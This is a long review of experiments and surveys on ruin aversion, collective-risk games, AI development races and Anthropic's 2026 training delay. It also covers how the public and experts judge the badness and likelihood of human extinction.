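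The mistake that Elga and colleagues found matters mainly when at least one disaster is very likely to be fatal to humanity. A commenter on Elga's Effective Altruism Forum post about the study pointed out that the example there starts with a survival chance of only 0.08%. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 99% and 98%, adding a percentage point to either one raises the overall chance by almost exactly the same amount, so buying the largest reduction in risk for each dollar works well.

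Their calculation also assumes that each extra dollar reduces risk by the same amount. In practice, the first million dollars spent on a neglected danger may achieve more than the hundredth, which is a reason to spread money more evenly. Participants may have followed this sensible rule in a task where it did not apply.

### Paying for survival itself

Caution in the Extinction Gambling Task could partly reflect ordinary risk aversion, since the safe lottery also makes earnings more predictable. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) designed a game that separates the desire for steady earnings from the desire to survive.

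Each participant managed a cash account whose balance moved at random, with a slight tendency to rise. Before each period, they set a limit on how much cash the account could hold. Whenever the balance went above the limit, they received the excess as pay, which they kept whatever happened later. If the account ran out, they were bankrupt and earned nothing more in that period. The period could end at any moment, and they then lost any cash still in the account.

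A high limit protects the account from bankruptcy, but it also means losing more money when the period ends. In one setting, the limit that earned the most also gave a high chance of survival, and participants moved towards it. In another, the limit that earned the most carried a much greater risk of bankruptcy, and participants kept too much cash in the account, even as they gained experience.

Ordinary risk aversion would have led participants to set lower limits than they did. In a supplement to the paper, Oprea shows that a limit of 7 gave the highest average earnings in both settings, and that people who disliked variable earnings should have set a lower one. Because money already withdrawn is safe, an extremely risk-averse person would set the limit at zero, withdraw everything at once and go bankrupt for certain. Typical participants could have earned more on average, and more predictably,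 by lowering their limits.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, does not easily explain the result either, because bankruptcy took away none of the money participants had already withdrawn. Oprea acknowledges that they might have disliked losing the chance to earn more, but that is close to an aversion to ruin.

This is better evidence for ruin aversion than the Extinction Gambling Task, because participants gave up money to survive when survival had no other benefit. It does not settle whether they valued survival for its own sake or wrongly believed it would earn them more. Outside the laboratory, staying in business usually helps people earn more, so participants may have applied a good general rule in an unusual case. Oprea varied the feedback, settings and wording of the game, and the bias persisted each time. Participants therefore probably did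 not just misunderstand the instructions, but they may still have acted out of mistaken habit.

### Going broke with a favourable coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, found much less concern about avoiding ruin. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that came up heads 60% of the time. The players, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, knew the odds and could bet any amount on each flip. They could keep whatever they had at the end, up to $250, though they learned of this limit only when a bet could take them past it.

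A player who bet between 10% and 20% of their money on heads each time had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. (The Kelly rule recommends 20%.) In practice only 21% of players reached it, even counting everyone who finished with $200 or more. Another 28% went bust, meaning they finished with less than $2.

The average bet was a sensible-looking 15% of a player's money, but many players switched between very small and very large bets, and 18 bet everything on a single flip. Betting everything on heads had a 40% chance of ending the game. Some players bet everything on tails, which had a 60% chance of ending it. In interviews, several players said they thought it best to increase their bets after losing, which is known as loss chasing.

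Neglect of opportunity cost probably played a part too. With good play, the chance to bet for half an hour was worth almost $240, so someone who staked their whole $25 early on was risking nearly ten times the amount in their account. The bet had a good expected return, since a 60% chance of $50 is worth $30. Players who looked only at that bet could easily overlook the value of the later bets they would miss if they lost.

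The results may differ from Oprea's because the two games had different rules. Oprea's participants chose a limit before each period, so they could not change their strategy during a bad run. They also played dozens of periods and could see the effects of their choices. Haghani and Dewey's players had to choose a new stake before every flip and had only one account. People may protect themselves better when they set a rule in advance, but the games differed in too many ways to be sure.

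### How much small stakes can tell us

Players in these experiments had little at stake. A typical player in the Extinction Gambling Task could lose about a pound, and the money in Elga and colleagues' study was hypothetical. Players who went extinct could close the browser and carry on with their day. Perfors and Van Dam note that researchers cannot ethically expose people to an actual catastrophe. They also could not rule out that the difference between 3,000 and 7,000 points was too small for their participants to care about.

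One advantage of small stakes is that researchers can compare players' choices with the strategy that earns the most on average. Winning or losing a pound hardly changes anyone's standard of living, so an extra penny should be worth about the same to players throughout the game. If the stakes were someone's life savings, it would be much harder to tell a mistake from a reasonable dislike of risk.

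People probably make some of the same errors of understanding when the risks are larger. Higher stakes do not make it easier to see that the chances of surviving each risk multiply together, or that a fatal loss rules out all later gains. People may think harder or ask for advice when more is at stake, but they may also panic. Elga and colleagues want to see their experiment repeated with policymakers, who might do better than members of the public.

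The experiments are much weaker evidence of how strongly people want to avoid real ruin. Nobody can infer from a one-pound loss how much money a person would give up to avoid a 5% chance of death. The games also reveal little about denial, because players get clear odds and have little reason to find the truth unpleasant. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know the odds, and thinking about them may be frightening.

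After discussing strategy with their players, Haghani and Dewey felt that most would do better if they could play again. Someone who goes broke in real life may not get another chance, so people have to learn from others' losses or from a game like this one.

Most of these experiments also let each player control their own survival. *Stage 1 Registered Report* proposes comparing people who play alone with groups who share the risk, which would help separate poor understanding from a failure to cooperate.

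## Why do groups run a shared risk of ruin that their members fear?

Groups often fail to prevent a shared disaster that their members fear, because each person can leave the effort to others. In experiments, groups usually protect themselves when they know exactly how much they must contribute in total, but usually contribute too little when they don't. Some AI developers who call their own work dangerous describe a similar problem, in which rivals would keep racing if one company stopped alone.

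### Paying into a common fund

Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the collective-risk game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. In each group, six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds they paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they could see what the others paid but could not talk. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

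| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Average left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay if they wanted the highest average earnings. At a 90% risk, paying left everyone five times better off, but half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly.

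A player's best choice depends on how much the others pay. If the other five pay €100 in total and the risk is 90%, a player who adds the last €20 keeps €20 for certain, while one who pays nothing keeps €4 on average. In general, filling the gap is worthwhile if the gap is smaller than €40 multiplied by the risk, which is €36 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. If the gap is bigger, or the others have already filled it, the player does better to pay nothing.

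At a 90% risk, the game can therefore settle into a pattern where everyone pays or one where nobody does. Each player should pay a fair share if everyone else does. But if nobody else pays, even a player who dreads the loss should keep their money, because one person can't fill the fund. Players can reduce this problem by making their payments conditional. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* describes a strategy of paying an equal amount each round as long as the others do the same.

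### Why an unknown threshold is so harmful

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players can communicate but may not know how much they need to pay. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

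Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 of 20 games. In each of the two failures, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. It made no significant difference whether players knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

In another 20 games, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. Sixteen of these groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. Average purchases fell from about 150 chips to fewer than 80.

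Groups run this risk because each extra chip does little to reduce it when the threshold is uncertain. When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, a player who refuses to spend €1 loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the ordinary payment. The player who buys the chip spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group as a whole gains €2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone paid.

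Players who didn't know the threshold also proposed higher targets than the other groups but contributed less. About four in five paid less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players who knew the threshold paid at least what they had pledged. Most players disliked risk, according to a questionnaire, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that players' attitudes to risk had no detectable effect on how they played.

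A follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg), predicted that groups would succeed if the uncertainty was small enough. By the same arithmetic, an extra €1 chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) gives the results, which fit this limit closely.

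| Where the threshold could lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Hurlstone and colleagues then ran their own version with 240 people in groups of six, using ten rounds so that players could react to one another. When players knew they needed $120, 90% of groups paid it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% paid $120, the average of that range. Uncertainty weakened cooperation in this game, but groups facing the uncertain target still paid about $101 on average, compared with the prediction of about $11 for purely selfish players.

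Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132. Of these, 70% paid at least $120, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement could have been chance. Only 20% paid the full $132 that would have made them safe, though it would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

A larger experiment suggests that uncertainty about the threshold does more harm when safety is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied 750 people in groups of five. When reaching the average threshold took half of everyone's money, groups paid about as much whether or not they knew the threshold, but when it took three quarters, uncertainty significantly reduced what they paid.

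Players in all these games at least knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worst when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, which is usually closer to what people face with real dangers.

These experiments cannot show whether groups fail because members won't cooperate or because they misunderstand the risk. In their *Stage 1 Registered Report*, Maier and colleagues plan to separate the two explanations and to test whether teaching players the best strategy or letting groups vote helps. The report contains no results because reviewers assess a Stage 1 plan before researchers collect the data.

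Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it saves by staying out, joining is in its own interest as long as others join too.

### A race to build AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

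Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0% and 100%, and more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing to that rival.

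Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The team behind can overtake only by setting its safety more than 20 percentage points below the leader's.

| Leader's safety level | Value to the team behind if it stays behind | Value if it just overtakes | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 | Overtake |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | Overtake |
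| 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | No gain from overtaking |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.10 | Stay behind |

The leader therefore cannot go above 40% safety without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both teams consider disaster the worst outcome. If they could agree that the leader would take every precaution, the leader's expected result would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the other team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

In this two-team case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 100%, so the race is safer with a bigger lead and less enmity. If enmity were 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and better information about everyone's capabilities can each increase the danger. Information helped in the threshold experiments, however, because players learned from it how much safety they needed rather than how far they could cut it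 and still win.

The model assumes that there is a single winner, that more safety always means less speed and that teams cannot make binding agreements. It shows how competition can produce a disaster that nobody wants, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Why some developers keep building

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has explained why he builds a technology he considers dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers work. He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals by example, partly because they compete for the same staff, and he calls this a "race to the top".

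Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has also rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he objects on the practical ground that this attitude leads to a backlash. We can infer little from this about how bad he thinks extinction would be.

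Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used hypothetical numbers to argue for continuing to build advanced AI. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and a rival goes ahead, the chance is 60%, but if Anthropic continues and has an even chance of finishing first, it is 70%. On these numbers, someone who cared only about preventing disaster should keep building.

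The argument depends on Anthropic being the safer developer. Staff at a rival could make the same argument about their own company, and they cannot both be right. If both companies have a 60% chance of developing AI safely, neither makes anyone safer by staying in the race.

It also assumes that an extra competitor does not make the others move faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads other companies to pursue it too. If that pressure lowered both companies' chances of a good outcome by 15 percentage points, staying in would give a 55% chance, worse than the 60% from leaving. Nobody has measured this effect. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he believes that Anthropic's good influence outweighs this. Mowshowitz replies that a company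 can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he thinks it would be less effective.

Other critics object to the options that Amodei considers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, not just slow down. This is good advice for a single driver, but in the threshold experiments, not knowing where the threshold was made each player less willing to pay for safety, because nobody could be sure that their own payment would matter.

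In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan answers the argument that stopping alone is useless, because the pause would be a temporary step meant to start negotiations. Its success would depend mainly on China's response.

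### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

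The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research, which includes most of the work that leads to more capable models, continues in the meantime.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this promise to matter more. He estimates that if developers kept to such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

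Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for legislation, by about four months. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. Both sets of estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

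### What their conduct reveals about ruin

People who build AI while warning of catastrophe may really fear it, as Dearnaley's example shows. A developer who wanted only to minimise the chance of ruin would build AI if doing so lowered the risk from 40% to 30%. The same developer might refuse even a 1% risk if refusing would remove it. Refusing does remove the risk in Jones's models, where society as a whole decides whether to adopt AI.

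Their conduct does not show that they fear ruin either, because a company that cared only about profit would also keep building. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. Believing that one's own company is the safest is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, though that does not make the belief false.

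Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than warnings. The delay suggests that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. A third replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

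Supporting a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice until the slowdown is binding. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain games proposed generous targets but then contributed less than they had promised. An enforceable limit on every serious competitor, including those in China, would be a stronger test of developers' support. A developer that opposed such a limit could no longer say it was building only because others would.

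## How bad and how likely do people think extinction and other irreversible losses are?

AI developers' conduct is weak evidence of how bad they think extinction would be, so this section turns to studies that ask people directly. Most people say that extinction would be very bad and that governments should try to prevent it. But most do not see it as different in kind from a disaster that leaves some survivors, unless someone prompts them to think about the future that would be lost. Their estimates of how likely extinction is vary enormously with the wording of the question.

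### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk*, 2019). Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

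Someone who counts only deaths should think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times as great as the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Someone who cares mainly about the future should think the second difference is greater, since the survivors of the first war could rebuild.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction as part of a set of studies with about 2,500 people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst (83% in the British sample) then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the one from 80% dead to extinction.

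Parfit was right about most people, since only 23% of these British participants and 19% of the Americans thought the second step was worse. The table shows how many of the other participants, who read altered versions of the question, chose the second step.

| What the catastrophe does | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
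| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Kills people, but humanity has a wonderful future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions draw attention away from the victims, because people probably feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and sterilisation kills nobody. Both changes made British participants more likely to think the end of the species was the worse step, although the American result for sterilisation could have been due to chance.

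Some participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. This roughly doubled the share who thought the step from 80% dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying. In the last version, participants also read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, and most then agreed with Parfit that the second step was worse.

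Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and neglect the long term. That is probably only part of the explanation, because half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still chose the first step after the reminder. Some of them may have considered the future and not valued it highly. In a separate study, 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, and on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Someone with those views has little reason to regret that future people will never exist.

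People would also have to value the future highly to choose the second step as the worse one. Suppose someone thinks that losing the future would be as bad as the deaths of half the people now alive. The first step kills 80% of humanity. The second kills the remaining 20% and also loses the future, which together would be as bad as 70% dying. This person would therefore choose the first step, even though they think the second is three and a half times as bad as its death toll alone. The second step becomes worse only if losing the future is as bad as the deaths of more than 60% of the people now alive. Many of those who chose the first step may therefore still have given the future some weight.

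People who prioritize preventing extinction answer differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and online groups, and kept those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version, 24 thought the second step was worse. The researchers suggest that this judgment may motivate people to work on preventing extinction. People may also have adopted it after joining a movement in which Parfit's argument is well known.

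### An important problem, but not the most important

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies between 2022 and 2024 with 2,147 people in the United States and China. About two thirds of those they asked said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. (Whether people expect the end of the world to be good or bad is also one of five beliefs in a scale that researchers gave to 1,409 Americans, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*.)

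In the first American sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 63% agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk and thought it was spending 2%.

People gave extinction less priority when they had to rank it against other problems. Another American sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes came lower. Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue, with some putting it near the top and others near the bottom.

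Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. Americans' median answer was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. In China the medians were 40% and 15%, but the differences between the countries could have been due to chance.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In the first American sample, 63% of participants had agreed that preventing extinction should be the top priority, but 71% gave a required chance for making it the top priority that was higher than their own estimate of the chance of extinction. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

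Two attempts to change people's priorities failed. In the first, some of the 1,000 participants began by considering a risk that could kill everyone in a city of a million people. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who would give top priority to a 10% risk to the city, and who went by expected deaths, should do the same for a 1 in 80,000 risk to everyone. Thinking about the city lowered the median chance of extinction that participants required before giving it top priority, but only from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues.

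In the second attempt, some of the 568 participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value. Most of them could apply it to practice problems, but they had about the same priorities as people who had not taken the course, and required about the same chance of extinction before they would prioritize preventing it. Their median estimate of the actual chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for the others, so if anything, the course weakened the case for making extinction the top priority.

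The averages in the two experiments cast some doubt on Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On the same scale from −3 to +3, participants in the first experiment leaned slightly towards extinction risk (about 0.5), while those in the second leaned slightly towards other issues (about −0.7). Both groups were American and were surveyed only two months apart, so their priorities may depend on details of the questionnaire.

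Requiring a chance of 30% is not necessarily unreasonable. People can think extinction would be terrible and still put healthcare first if they doubt that more money would do much to prevent extinction. They can have that doubt and still agree that humanity could reduce the risk "at least slightly." These participants may have considered extinction a low priority or been somewhat fatalistic, but few seem to have denied the danger.

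### How the question changes the number

Members of the public and experts give surprisingly similar percentages. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's mind much.

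In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says his team also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The team then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them again.

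| Who answered | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| The public | 5% | 2% |
| The public, after seeing the odds of rare events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Showing members of the public example probabilities made their median estimate of the chance of extinction 750,000 times smaller. Some people chose the lowest number they saw, and when the researchers removed the lowest examples, several chose the lowest one left. These people may only have meant that extinction is very unlikely.

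Neither of the public's answers is obviously better. If the risk stayed constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last about another 1,500 years, while a 1 in 15 million chance would mean more than a billion years, thousands of times longer than humanity has existed.

Karger thinks people often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Even a well-informed person can give a probability that seems not to match their attitude. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about AI, but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

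The public's estimates also differ between surveys that ask for a percentage. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) cite an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, not 2%. The most common answer was about 1%, so many people must have given much higher numbers.

Elsey and Moss also asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Without a list to choose from, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% who mentioned climate change. When the polling company YouGov offered a list the year before, 17% chose AI and 38% chose climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it would sound silly.

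Questions that use words instead of numbers can make people sound much more alarmed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026. If everyone who answered "likely" in the first poll meant "more likely than not", the median American put the chance above 50%, far higher than in the surveys that asked for percentages. Americans may have become more worried since those surveys, but many people probably also call a terrible outcome "somewhat likely" when they think its chance is well below half.

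AI researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which each researcher answered one of three versions of the extinction question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 answers to the most general version. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This version set no time limit and included permanent, severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so its median is not directly comparable with the public's estimates.

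Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%, with answers that varied far less. The models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of expert surveys. Someone who asks several chatbots could therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

Individual researchers often give higher estimates in public than the survey medians. CBS News reports one example in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two more: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not coordinate a slowdown. Journalists are more likely to report striking estimates, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a typical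 researcher thinks. Surveys are a better guide, including to opinion on policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Dread and large accidents

People's fear of a danger depends on more than the number of deaths it causes. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of features, and found that some features tend to go together. Hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once score highly on what Slovic called the dread factor. Nuclear power scores much higher than cars, although cars kill far more people. Dread can also change behaviour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, even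 though driving was more dangerous.

Economists call people catastrophe averse if, when two risks have the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one with the less variable death toll. Such people would care more about preventing one accident that kills 100 people than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed the experiments in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

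In one of these studies, 222 people considered accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger (2010) points out in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* that many government agencies nevertheless give extra weight to large accidents to reflect public opinion. In Rheinberger's experiment on road safety, people's choices implied that they considered one accident with five deaths about as bad as four accidents with one death each.

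Rheinberger and Treich discuss several possible reasons. People become less sensitive to each extra death as the total rises, so 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100. Some of Rheinberger's participants also blamed the authorities for repeated small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance.

Fairness matters too. In another study, 53 people had to divide a scarce medicine among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. Either way, ten people would die on average. All but one participant chose equal shares, even though this made the death toll slightly more variable. They chose equal shares because they thought this was fairer, and few can have wanted the extra variability.

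There are exceptions. *Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports a study in which most people would rather lose one unidentified member of a group of 100 for certain than expose all 100 to separate 1% risks of death. One person dies on average in both cases, but the separate risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more. A later study found the opposite preference. In another exception, participants considering nuclear accidents that could kill thousands of people focused on the size of the disaster and paid little attention to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich think dread may explain why people responded differently to nuclear power and road accidents.

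The wording of a choice can reverse which option most people prefer. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to an imagined disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the options described how many people would live, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options described how many would die, 78% preferred the gamble.

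Nearly all the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Even the largest disaster in the review, with 200 million deaths, would leave most of humanity alive. The studies therefore cannot settle whether people think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, as Jones believes many do. But they suggest that a high death toll alone would not make people think this.

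### Does it matter that the loss is permanent?

Dread is also a poor measure of how people feel about permanence. A hazard can score highly on dread because it seems uncontrollable or could kill many people at once, even if society would recover quickly. To isolate permanence, researchers would need to keep the death toll the same and change only what happens afterwards. For example, they could compare a disaster that kills 80% of people, after which society recovers, with one that kills 80% and leaves the survivors unable to rebuild.

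The closest evidence comes from Schubert and colleagues, who reminded participants to consider the long term. The death tolls stayed the same, but many more participants judged the step to extinction to be the worse one. This suggests that permanence matters to people once they think about it. But the reminder also mentioned a long future, so participants may have responded to how much humanity would lose rather than to the fact that it could never recover.

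The sterilisation version removes the killing, so the main difference between the last two outcomes is the end of humanity. Even then, fewer than half of participants in either country thought the step to extinction was worse. For most people, the permanent end of the species apparently does not by itself outweigh harm to 80% of the people now alive.

There is little evidence on this question, or on attitudes to extinction in general. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes an American research project running until 2028, calls the scientific literature "scanty" and says the project will be the first systematic study of how the public responds to human extinction and the disasters that might cause it.

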